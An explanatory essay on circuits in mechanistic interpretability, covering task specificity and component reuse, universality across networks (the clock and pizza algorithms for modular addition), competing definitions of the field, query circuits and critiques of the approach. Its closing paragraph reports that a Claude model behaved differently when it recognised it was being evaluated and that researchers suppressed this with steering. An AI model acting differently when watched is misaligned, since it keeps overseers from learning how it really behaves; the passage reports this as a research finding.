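Li and Subramani found that circuits made of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific to their tasks as circuits made of neurons. The gap was 28.3 per cent of the model's original accuracy for features and 29.7 per cent for neurons. Supporters of the weight-based definition might expect features to do better, since a feature is supposed to have a single meaning. The feature circuits were about a tenth of the size of the neuron circuits. Average reuse was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, whereas for heads and MLPs it was above 90 per cent on every task. Larger autoencoders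 didn't raise reuse in the three tasks where the researchers tried them.

One experiment with these features helps to explain the low reuse. On the indirect-object task, 256 features were important in at least half of the examples, but removing them all left accuracy at 100 per cent. Removing each example's own most important features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani concluded that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A circuit made only of the common features would therefore leave out the part of the computation that selects the name.

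These results come from fairly small models and tasks with short, fixed answers. A larger model might have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific, and the results might differ for longer tasks.

### Enough for a task or needed by it

Some neuroscientists hold that the human brain has a language network separate from the regions used for reasoning. Hanna and colleagues compared ten language tasks to find out whether language models have a similar division. Five of the tasks were formal, such as subject–verb agreement, and five were functional, meaning that they need reasoning or knowledge, such as naming a country's capital.

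They used circuits of edges between heads and MLPs, and for each task kept just enough edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.85. Most of these circuits shared little, with a median overlap of 0.11 between two tasks and 0.15 between two formal tasks. Closely related tasks overlapped more. The overlap was 0.43 between naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, and it averaged 0.27 among three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects, including the indirect-object task.

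These circuits all contained every MLP, and most of the edges they had in common ran from one MLP to another, at all depths of the model. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone". Leaving out this backbone cut the size of each circuit by at least half but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

They also tested cross-task faithfulness, or how well the circuit for one task could perform another. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones. Between the two groups, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When they grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own cluster. This is some evidence of a division between formal and functional tasks, although even within a group most circuits performed each other's tasks poorly.

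This result and Li and Subramani's can both be right if language models work like the three-output network, where h2 isn't enough for exclusive-or but exclusive-or fails without it. Hanna and colleagues tested whether one task's circuit is enough for another task, while Li and Subramani tested whether the other task needs it. A circuit can look specific in the first test because it can't perform the other task, even if the other task needs it.

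The studies disagree about how much node circuits overlap. When Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with heads and MLPs as nodes, most overlaps were still low. Their node circuits were larger, at about a quarter of the model, but size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the overlap between Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits stayed high when they kept 30 per cent of the components. The studies also used different tasks and different rules for choosing nodes, and nobody has tested which difference is responsible.

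### Circuits for operations on strings

Circuits may also overlap because a model reuses the same parts for similar tasks. According to Li and Subramani, Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that in GPT-2 Medium the indirect-object circuit shared 78 per cent of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Both tasks require the model to pick the right item from a short list, so it would make sense for them to use the same heads.

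Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied reuse with tasks whose relationships were known in advance. They trained a small transformer to perform ten string operations. Given A B C, for example, "copy" returns A B C, "echo" returns A B C C, "repeat" returns A B C A B C and "reverse" returns C B A. They used mask optimisation to find a circuit of neurons for each operation.

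The copy circuit was the smallest, and the other circuits contained most of it. The circuits for echo, repeat and "swap", which exchanges the first and last items, could also copy, but the copy circuit couldn't do their tasks. We would expect this if the model had one set of neurons for copying and added others for the rest of each operation.

Combining circuits sometimes produced a new ability. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform echo, but the two together did so with 78 per cent accuracy. Other combinations worked less well. The swap and reverse circuits together reached 33 per cent on "shift", which moves the first item to the end. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit may simply push the activations towards a state in which the full model performs echo. If so, the result is weaker evidence that the full model builds echo from repeat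 and reverse.

Two of their other results are also reasons for caution. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift had some of the highest overlaps, between 0.36 and 0.42, but were worse than most at each other's tasks. The copy circuit scored 0.64 for faithfulness on swap, but copying and swapping give the same output everywhere except at the two ends, where the circuit scored 0.01. A circuit can therefore score well on another task while still doing its original one, because the two tasks have similar answers.

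The study makes a good case for reuse in one small model trained on operations designed to be combined. It doesn't show that the components shared by addition and science questions in a large language model serve a similar purpose.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

A microprocessor is a useful comparison because engineers already know what its parts do. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 3,510-transistor chip in an early Atari games console. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviours.

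"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled a simulated chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect on whether the games started, while disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might wrongly conclude that the transistors needed only for Donkey Kong were specific to that game.

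Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and none is specialised for a game. A transistor that is necessary only for Donkey Kong among these three games may well be necessary for a fourth. Recording the transistors' activity didn't solve the problem either, because some of them closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel although they had no direct part in setting it.

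The neuron circuits' gap of nearly 30 points is relative to five other tasks, and a different five might give a different result. The two halves of ARC show how this could happen, because their neuron circuits overlap much more than any others do. If all the comparison tasks had been science questions, the circuits would probably have looked less specific. A large gap shows that the other tasks tested depend less on a circuit, but it doesn't show that the circuit is for the task it is named after.

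Jonas and Kording suggest that removing parts would reveal more if the chip could run a program that did only one thing, such as repeating the same arithmetic operation at every step. Circuit researchers attempt this by using narrow tasks. But even to add two numbers, a language model must process the prompt, identify the task and produce an answer in the right form, and other tasks need many of the same steps.

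### Shared parts and the role sense of function

Li and Subramani themselves offer a defense of circuits, which is that a lack of specificity is a failure only if each task should have its own parts. A programmer who needs to sort a list in three places normally writes one sorting routine and reuses it, and training may lead networks to reuse components in a similar way. On this view, the absence of transistors specific to Donkey Kong is a sign of good design, and the components that many tasks share are worth studying for their own sake.

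This is a fair reply to the demand for specificity, but it doesn't show that the shared components are reusable routines. Many programs need both a processor's adder and its clock, and removing either could stop every game. Removal therefore doesn't distinguish the two, although only the adder performs a step we would mention in explaining how a program gets its answer.

Li and Subramani looked for the difference in one of the Llama models, where 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLPs, which they didn't analyse further. Of the three attention heads, one sent about three quarters of its attention from the end of the prompt to the beginning-of-text marker, whatever the task, so it seems more like the clock. Another sent nearly three quarters of its attention, on average, to the body of the prompt. In three of the tasks, a large share went to the words that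 the answer depends on: 34 per cent to the digits in a sum, 47 per cent to the "true" and "false" values in a Boolean expression, and 47 per cent to the names in an indirect-object sentence. This head could be a routine for fetching relevant information, though they measured only where it attended, not what it passed on.

A shared component can still have a function if "function" means role, because a role in Cummins's sense is always relative to some capacity of the whole. In the three-output network, h2 cancels the count for exclusive-or, reduces it for "or" and supplies the answer for "and". All three descriptions are true, but which one applies depends on the task.

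A claim such as "this head moves names in the indirect-object task" can therefore be correct even if the head also works on the coloured-objects task. A successful ablation isn't enough to show that the head is for indirect objects, and it doesn't show what the head contributes either. Patching gives better evidence of the head's contribution, as when Wang and colleagues altered the position information that certain heads passed on.

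The three-output network also suggests that connections may be specific to a task even when tasks share units. Removing h2 breaks every task, but cutting its connection to the exclusive-or output affects only exclusive-or. Hanna and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their circuits all contained the same MLPs but mostly different edges. To test this directly, researchers would have to remove each task's edges from the intact model and measure the damage to the other tasks.

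The distinction matters to people who want to change a model's behaviour. Li and Subramani warn that editing an MLP's weights to correct one fact may affect other tasks that use the same weights. They think their results apply less directly to methods that change a particular direction in the activations, which can leave most of what a component does unchanged.

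## Do different networks perform the same function in the same way?

A published circuit usually comes from one network. It may not describe other networks that perform the same function, because they may do so in a different way. If training always led to similar features and connections, the three definitions of a circuit would largely agree, because networks that performed the same task would also share an algorithm and a pattern of weights. But if networks perform the same function with different features and connections, they don't have the same circuit under the weight-based definition, and we would have to compare their tasks or algorithms instead.

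### The universality claim of 2020

The third speculative claim in *Zoom In*, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. Olah and colleagues supported it by finding curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image networks with different architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also saw a couple of low-level features recur in models trained on Places365, another set of photographs, and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch.

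Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet compared networks systematically. Earlier researchers had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but correlated neurons can represent different things. For example, a detector for the texture of fur and a detector for a dog's body would fire on many of the same photographs. Olah and colleagues wanted to establish what a feature represents in each network, find matching features over several layers, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them. The two detectors described above are examples of matching features, so they support only the first part of this test. They also come from early layers, where similarity is least surprising, since most researchers already accepted that image networks learn much the same filters in the first layer.

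Olah and colleagues thought circuits research could continue without universality, but would have to change. If universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could build a kind of periodic table of visual features. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these don't change every year.

### Adding numbers on a clock face

Arithmetic allows a more controlled comparison than photographs because we know exactly what the network has to compute. In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1.

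Neel Nanda and others trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and found that it used trigonometry. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this procedure the clock algorithm. For a modulus p, it has three steps:

1. Place each number t on a circle, at the point (cos wt, sin wt). Here w = 2πk/p, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. Combine the points for the inputs a and b into the point for their sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and the matching formula for the sine.
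3. Give each possible answer c the logit cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

With p = 12 and k = 1, the circle is an ordinary clock face. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. A trained network usually has several circles with different frequencies and adds up their logits.

The second step involves multiplying one input's values by the other's, which a neuron's weighted sum can't do. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the information it copies by a score that also depends on the input.

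### The pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues tested what happens when attention can't do the multiplication. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always weighted the two inputs equally. Both learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, but the second network then averaged the two points, which gives a point inside the circle.

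The table shows where it lies on a 12-hour clock face, with angles measured clockwise from 0 (that is, from 12 o'clock).

| Inputs | Correct answer | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 11 and 2 | 1 | 15° | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 8 and 5 | 1 | 195° | 0.71 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | None | 0 |

All the pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, which runs from 15° to 195°. Each answer has its own line, at half the answer's angle on the clock. The network therefore has to double the angle, and it can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for a network with ReLU neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting logit is:

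|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock algorithm's logit. The correct answer therefore gets a weaker signal when the two inputs are far apart on the circle. In the worst case, shown in the last two rows of the table, both midpoints are at the centre, so the network can't distinguish an answer of 8 from an answer of 10.

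An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite pairs are still unreliable. Using several circles helps because each frequency puts the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the pizza network's circles, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three it was 91.4 per cent. The clock network needed only three circles to get every answer right.

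### Which network learns which algorithm

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how the logits change when each input's point is moved slightly, and a value of 1 means the two effects are perfectly symmetrical. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of the points, so moving either one has the same effect, whereas in the clock algorithm the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. Gradient symmetricity was 0.99 for the network with constant attention and 0.33 for the other network.

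The second measure, distance irrelevance, is low when the correct answer's logit depends heavily on the difference between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the other. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

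They then trained many networks with attention set between these two extremes. Networks with little attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those with more attention mostly learned the clock algorithm. The transition was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed more attention to learn the clock algorithm. Some networks near the boundary may have used the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others.

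The evidence for two algorithms on this one task comes only from networks that placed the numbers on circles. These made up 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of these for later. Most of the networks they trained may therefore have used some third method.

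### The same algorithm for many groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third, subject to a few conditions. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) used groups to study universality because groups provide many related tasks with known answers.

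They proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. It uses what mathematicians call a representation, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the steps are:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined element.
3. Give each possible answer c a logit equal to the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and here it is largest when c is correct.

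For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the logit is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case. For rearrangements, the simplest useful representation is the sign, which is +1 if an even number of swaps produces the rearrangement and −1 if an odd number does. Multiplying the signs of two rearrangements gives the sign of the answer, but 60 of the 120 possible answers have that sign, so a network needs another representation to choose among them.

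Chughtai and colleagues first studied one network with a single hidden layer, trained on rearrangements of five objects. It used two representations, the sign and the standard representation, which together explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in its logits. The test loss fell by 70 per cent when the researchers kept only this part of the logits, which suggests that most of the rest was noise. Because the logits alone can't show how a network arrived at them, the researchers also examined the network's weights and activations, where they found the expected matrix entries.

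The team then trained networks with different architectures on several groups. They found the same general algorithm in every network, but the networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Changing only the random starting weights could change all three. In the first network, the sign representation appeared after about 250 passes through the training data and the standard representation after about 50,000.

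Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish two forms of universality. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits form in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that models share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. They consider their results good evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. A researcher who knew the algorithm could list every circuit a new network might contain, but would still have to examine the network to learn which ones it had.

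Later work challenged even the general algorithm. Stander and colleagues (2024) trained networks on rearrangements under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). In modular addition, a coset is a set of numbers that all leave the same remainder when divided by some factor of the modulus. Because two teams found different algorithms in networks of the same kind, some of the apparent variety between networks may come from the researchers' interpretations.

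### Are the clock and the pizza really different?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are both versions of a more abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us work out a sum modulo 12 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For 10 + 3, both remainders are 1. The numbers from 0 to 11 that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 are 1, 5 and 9, and only 1 also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the answer is 1.

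A circle can represent these remainders. With a modulus of 12 and a frequency of 4, the numbers 1, 4, 7 and 10 all land on the same point, so the circle shows only the remainder after division by 3. Because 59 is prime, a modulus of 59 gives every number its own point. But a neuron still responds similarly to numbers that are close together on its circle, and McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and with enough frequencies, only the correct answer fits all the groupings.

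The team tested this in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, a sum of two waves, one for each input, closely matched the behaviour of most neurons. Replacing the neurons with these waves usually left the network's accuracy unchanged. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts, but it also depended on the architecture. In networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding (the step that turns each number into a list of activations), it was about half the modulus. Adding an embedding or another layer reduced it to a handful.

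McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and pizza networks to programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. On this view, the networks share an algorithm but implement it differently.

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by much of the same team, goes further and argues that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. The researchers grouped neurons by frequency and examined the pattern formed by each group's activations, before the ReLU, over all pairs of inputs. If attention had already added the angles, all pairs with the same answer would land on the same point of a circle, whereas if it had only averaged the points, the pairs would fill a disc. The researchers downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained,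 and the activations in both formed a disc. They found a similar pattern in hundreds of networks they trained themselves.

This is strong evidence against a sharp division between two algorithms, particularly because it includes one of the original clock networks. However, an appendix to the same paper reports that gradient symmetricity still separates networks with ordinary attention from those with constant attention fairly well, though not in every case. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also respond directly to a + b, as the clock algorithm requires. The two kinds of network therefore seem to differ in degree.

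Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also studied a network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together. Its activations formed a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes four dimensions instead of two. They still place it in the same family because a torus can be flattened into a disc. They suggest that all these networks break down the same overall map, from pairs of numbers to their sum, in different ways. This is a loose standard for sameness. Any network that starts with numbers on circles and gets the right answers must map the pair to its sum somehow, so at this level of detail the shared algorithm is little more than the task, just as bubble sort is little more than sorting if we ignore its intermediate lists.

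### The same task in different language models

Researchers have compared far fewer circuits across language models. The most useful evidence comes from the indirect-object task, for which GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use the same circuit and the Pythia models share a different one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* reports that, in the study of the Pythia models by Tigges and colleagues (2024), larger models needed more components to carry out the circuit.

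Models of different sizes have different numbers of layers and heads, so we can match a head in one with a head in another only by what it does. "The same circuit" therefore can't mean the same components. Within each family, the same roles recur, but the number of heads that fill them changes. Each model has its own circuit, of its own size, under the task definition, but all the Pythia models can share one under the algorithm definition.

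If this holds more generally, researchers could save a lot of work by studying a small model and applying the result to larger ones. Sun and Toneva suggest that an explanation of how the 160-million-parameter Pythia model performs this task should also apply to the 2.8-billion-parameter one. But the evidence comes from only one task in two model families. The families also differ in both training data and architecture, so we don't know which difference led to the different circuits.

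### The same rhythm from different settings

Biologists face a similar question about nervous systems. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled a crustacean circuit that produces a rhythm, and found that very different settings for its cells and synapses could produce the same rhythm. A model can show that such variety is possible, but not how much real animals vary. The result is still a good reason not to infer similar settings from similar behaviour.

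Other evidence from biology favours universality. Olah and colleagues note that curve detectors are also believed to exist in biological brains, and some neuroscientists suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might too. If researchers discovered a feature in an artificial network and then found it in an animal, Olah and colleagues would count this as extremely strong evidence for universality. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a feature can recur even if the settings that produce it don't.

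### How much has to match

Barez and colleagues define weak and strong universality differently from Chughtai and colleagues. In Barez and colleagues' weak form, models converge on the same algorithms or patterns of computation. In the strong form, their internal representations converge as well. They conclude that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support the weak form. The strong form has less support, and recent studies have found that the similarity scores used as evidence for it are fragile.

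Similar representations don't guarantee similar algorithms. According to Zhong and colleagues, the clock and pizza networks both placed their inputs on circles but then processed them differently. A high similarity score for the embeddings would not have revealed this difference.

Two networks can also use the same algorithm with different features. Suppose two of them use the clock algorithm for a modulus of 12, one with a frequency of 1 and the other with a frequency of 5. The numbers on the second network's circle are in the order 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1 and so on. A neuron that responds strongly to 3 will also respond fairly strongly to 2 and 4 in the first network, but to 10 and 8 in the second. The two networks have the same circuit under the algorithm definition because the steps are the same, but different circuits under the weight-based definition because the features represent different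 properties of the numbers.

Supporters of the weight-based definition could ignore changes of scale in the exclusive-or networks because the features stayed the same, but a change of frequency changes the features. To ignore that too, they would have to match features by their place in the procedure, as the algorithm definition does, instead of by what the features represent.

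## Circuits within mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability grew out of circuit research, but much of the work now given that name doesn't involve circuits. Chris Olah coined the term and first used it publicly in the series of articles that began with *Zoom In*, which aimed to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". At the time, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah wanted a term to distinguish circuits from these maps, which researchers were beginning to distrust.

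Since about 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying what the neurons, layers and attention patterns of language models represent. From 2018 they had a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP. The circuits researchers largely continued this work when they turned to language models in 2021. But many who joined them came from other fields, often because they worried about the risks of AI, and shared their results on blogs and forums. Some of the established NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing methods, while others adopted the newcomers' name, "mechanistic interpretability", which attracted students and funding.

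As a result, Saphra and Wiegreffe find four senses of "mechanistic interpretability" in use:

- The narrow technical sense covers research that finds causal mechanisms linking a network's input to its output through its intermediate representations.
- The broad technical sense covers any study of a network's internals.
- The narrow cultural sense covers whatever the community that formed around the circuits work produces.
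- The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

The cultural senses of "mechanistic" explain some odd classifications. In a 2022 guide to the field, Nanda classified activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper he credited with the technique. That paper used activation patching to edit a model's factual knowledge. Gradient-based scoring, the basis of many saliency maps, has also returned to the field in methods such as edge attribution patching.

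A few researchers would narrow the technical sense further by requiring a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude most of the early work. The curve detector studies would not qualify because they end in a neuron rather than at the model's output. Induction heads by themselves would not qualify either, because a full account would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it turns what the head copies into a prediction.

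### Defining the field by its explanations

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that the field needs philosophers' help to clarify its concepts and ways of explaining. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) attempt this kind of clarification by defining the field through the explanations it seeks. These must be model-level (about the network itself), ontic (about things that really exist in it, rather than a story that satisfies the listener), causal-mechanistic (showing step by step how causes produce the result) and falsifiable.

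Ayonrinde and Jaburi also separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, which the usual tests of task circuits measure. It is explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer also closely match the model's activations. Suppose we explain the first exclusive-or network with the second one's procedure. The outputs agree on all four inputs, so the explanation is behaviourally faithful. It is not explanatorily faithful, because for (1, 1) it predicts hidden values of 0 and 0, while the network's are 2 and 1.

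Read literally, this test is very strict. The rescaled version of the first exclusive-or network still counts and corrects, but its count for (1, 1) is 4 instead of 2, so the old explanation fails. To let it pass, we would have to allow for a change of scale, and then we would again have to choose which maps between an algorithm and a network to permit.

The table applies these definitions to work from earlier sections. Nobody wrote the definitions with these cases in mind, so some entries are judgements. The broad cultural sense would include every row.

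| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Ayonrinde and Jaburi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors, with the handmade replacement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect-object circuit, with a role for each type of head | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| List of edges from ACDC, with no account of what they do | Partly | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| Attribution graph, before any test on the original model | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
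| Linear probe, with no intervention | No | Yes | Depends on who trained it | No |

The ACDC row matters most for the meaning of "circuit", because such a list counts as a circuit under the task definition but is not yet an explanation by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard.

### Circuits, probes, saliency maps and steering

The methods of the wider field answer different questions. Take a model that continues "The keys on the cabinet" with "are":

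| Method | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which words in the prompt most affect the probability of "are"? | How the model uses those words |
| Probe | Can a simple classifier tell from the activations at "cabinet" that the subject is plural? | Whether the model uses this information |
| Steering | If we add a "plural" direction to the activations, does "are" become more likely? | How the model normally produces and uses that direction |
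| Circuit | Which components carry the information from "keys" to the end of the prompt, and what does each do with it? | Whether other components could do the same, and what happens on other prompts |

A probe can read information that the network doesn't use. The idle neuron that we added to the first exclusive-or network always equals x, so a probe could read x from it perfectly, although removing the neuron changes nothing. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that, in badly designed experiments, probes even seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Steering gives causal evidence, but that evidence is limited. Barez and colleagues give the example of a single direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request. The model may also represent refusal in other ways, so finding one effective direction doesn't show what normally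 makes the model refuse.

Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic if it examines a model's internals and supports its causal claims with interventions. A probe can therefore be part of a mechanistic study if researchers go on to change the direction it found. Barez and colleagues also treat a circuit as only one way of describing a mechanism, so a network's mechanism can be explained without a circuit. In the 1990s, for example, researchers described recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, as finite-state automata, which are lists of internal states with rules for moving between them.

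### Capability circuits and query circuits

Circuit research has divided into work on two kinds of circuit. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) distinguish capability circuits, which explain how a model performs a whole task, from query circuits, which explain its answer to one input. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey. The indirect-object circuit is a capability circuit, while attribution graphs are query circuits.

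An attribution graph needs a transcoder, which takes extra compute and introduces errors. Wu and Barez avoid both problems by looking for query circuits in the original model, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes, but these nodes are harder to interpret than features.

They first had to change the measure of faithfulness. On an ordinary exam question, a model may do little better than on a corrupted version, and the usual formula then divides by a very small number. In one case, the model scored −0.04 on the original question, −0.16 on the corrupted one, and the circuit scored 0.10. (The score is the probability of the right answer minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.) The usual formula gives a faithfulness of more than 2, although the circuit favours the right answer and the model doesn't. Their replacement is:

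normalised deviation faithfulness = 1 − min(|b − m| / |b − b′|, 1)

where m is the circuit's score, b is the model's score on the original question and b′ is its score on the corrupted one. Here the circuit misses the model's score by 0.14, which is more than the 0.12 between the model's two scores, so its faithfulness is 0.

Finding a circuit for one input was also harder than finding one for a task. In GPT-2 small, 1,000-edge circuits for single indirect-object sentences recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a circuit of the same size for the whole dataset recovered about 65 per cent. On astronomy questions in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, EAP-IG needed about a quarter of all the edges to beat a random selection. Wu and Barez suggest that gradients from a single input are noisy and that averaging over a dataset reduces the noise.

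They noticed, however, that when a search on a sentence failed to find a faithful circuit, a search on a paraphrase could find one for the original sentence. They therefore used best-of-N sampling, which produces several candidate circuits and keeps the best. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the resulting circuits used only 1.3 per cent of the model's edges and recovered about 60 per cent of its performance on average. This suggests that the earlier circuits were large because the search was poor, not because the questions needed so much of the model. But a single question gives only one score to match, and the more candidates we try, the more likely it is that one will match by luck. It would be better to test the chosen circuit with an intervention that wasn't used to select it.

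Both kinds of circuit usually explain the choice of a single next token. Barez and colleagues consider it an open problem to explain behaviour that unfolds over a long answer.

### Six research orientations

Barez and colleagues sort the field into six orientations, which differ in what they hope to achieve:

- Pragmatic interpretability looks for whatever helps with a concrete safety problem, whether or not anyone fully understands the model.
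- Ambitious interpretability aims to reverse engineer the model's computation completely.
- Developmental interpretability studies how representations and abilities form during training.
- Interpretability across time tries to predict and control that process, so that harmful behaviour never develops.
- Introspective interpretability trains models to report on their own internal processes.
- Automated interpretability hands the discovery and explanation of features and circuits to software.

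Circuits are central only to the ambitious orientation, where their faithfulness is one of the main measures of progress. In the other orientations, they are one tool among several. For instance, a researcher in the developmental orientation may track when a circuit forms, and one in the introspective orientation may check a model's report about itself against a circuit.

### The case against circuits

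Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field should get fewer resources, partly because circuits take so much labour for what they explain. The study of Chinchilla took months to find the heads involved in choosing an answer letter. When the researchers slightly changed the format of the questions, the components they had identified did less well, so they had found only part of the explanation. Choosing the right letter is also a very small part of what a language model does.

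A second argument would apply however much labour was available. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph captured the model's behaviour, we could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. A short explanation has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians in images, somebody would have solved the problem long ago.

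Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that neurons and circuits are the right units of analysis. They think large networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. They note as evidence that models often keep much the same overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. Features may not be the right units either. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, partly because they had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Barez and colleagues suggest that some of a model's computations may have no faithful description in human language.

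Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks helped develop, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers use these patterns to make a model more honest or harder to attack, for example, without first working out the mechanism.

Some of their examples aren't evidence against circuits. For example, they list the failure of saliency maps among the disappointments of mechanistic interpretability, although Olah chose the term "mechanistic interpretability" to exclude saliency maps. The Chinchilla study and the removal of layers are more relevant. So are results they don't mention, such as the many interchangeable edges in circuits for copying text, and the finding that removing one task's heads and MLPs often harms other tasks just as much.

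### The pragmatic turn

Introducing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was "probably dead". Later that year, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models in place of the problems they expect from more powerful ones. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and trying more complicated ones only when those fail.

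Nanda (2025) gives an example from Anthropic in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised that it was being evaluated, which made its safety tests hard to interpret. Researchers suppressed this awareness by steering the model with a direction they found in its activations, and this simple method worked better than more complex ones. They could then see how the model behaved without the awareness, although they had not found the circuit it uses to recognise a test.

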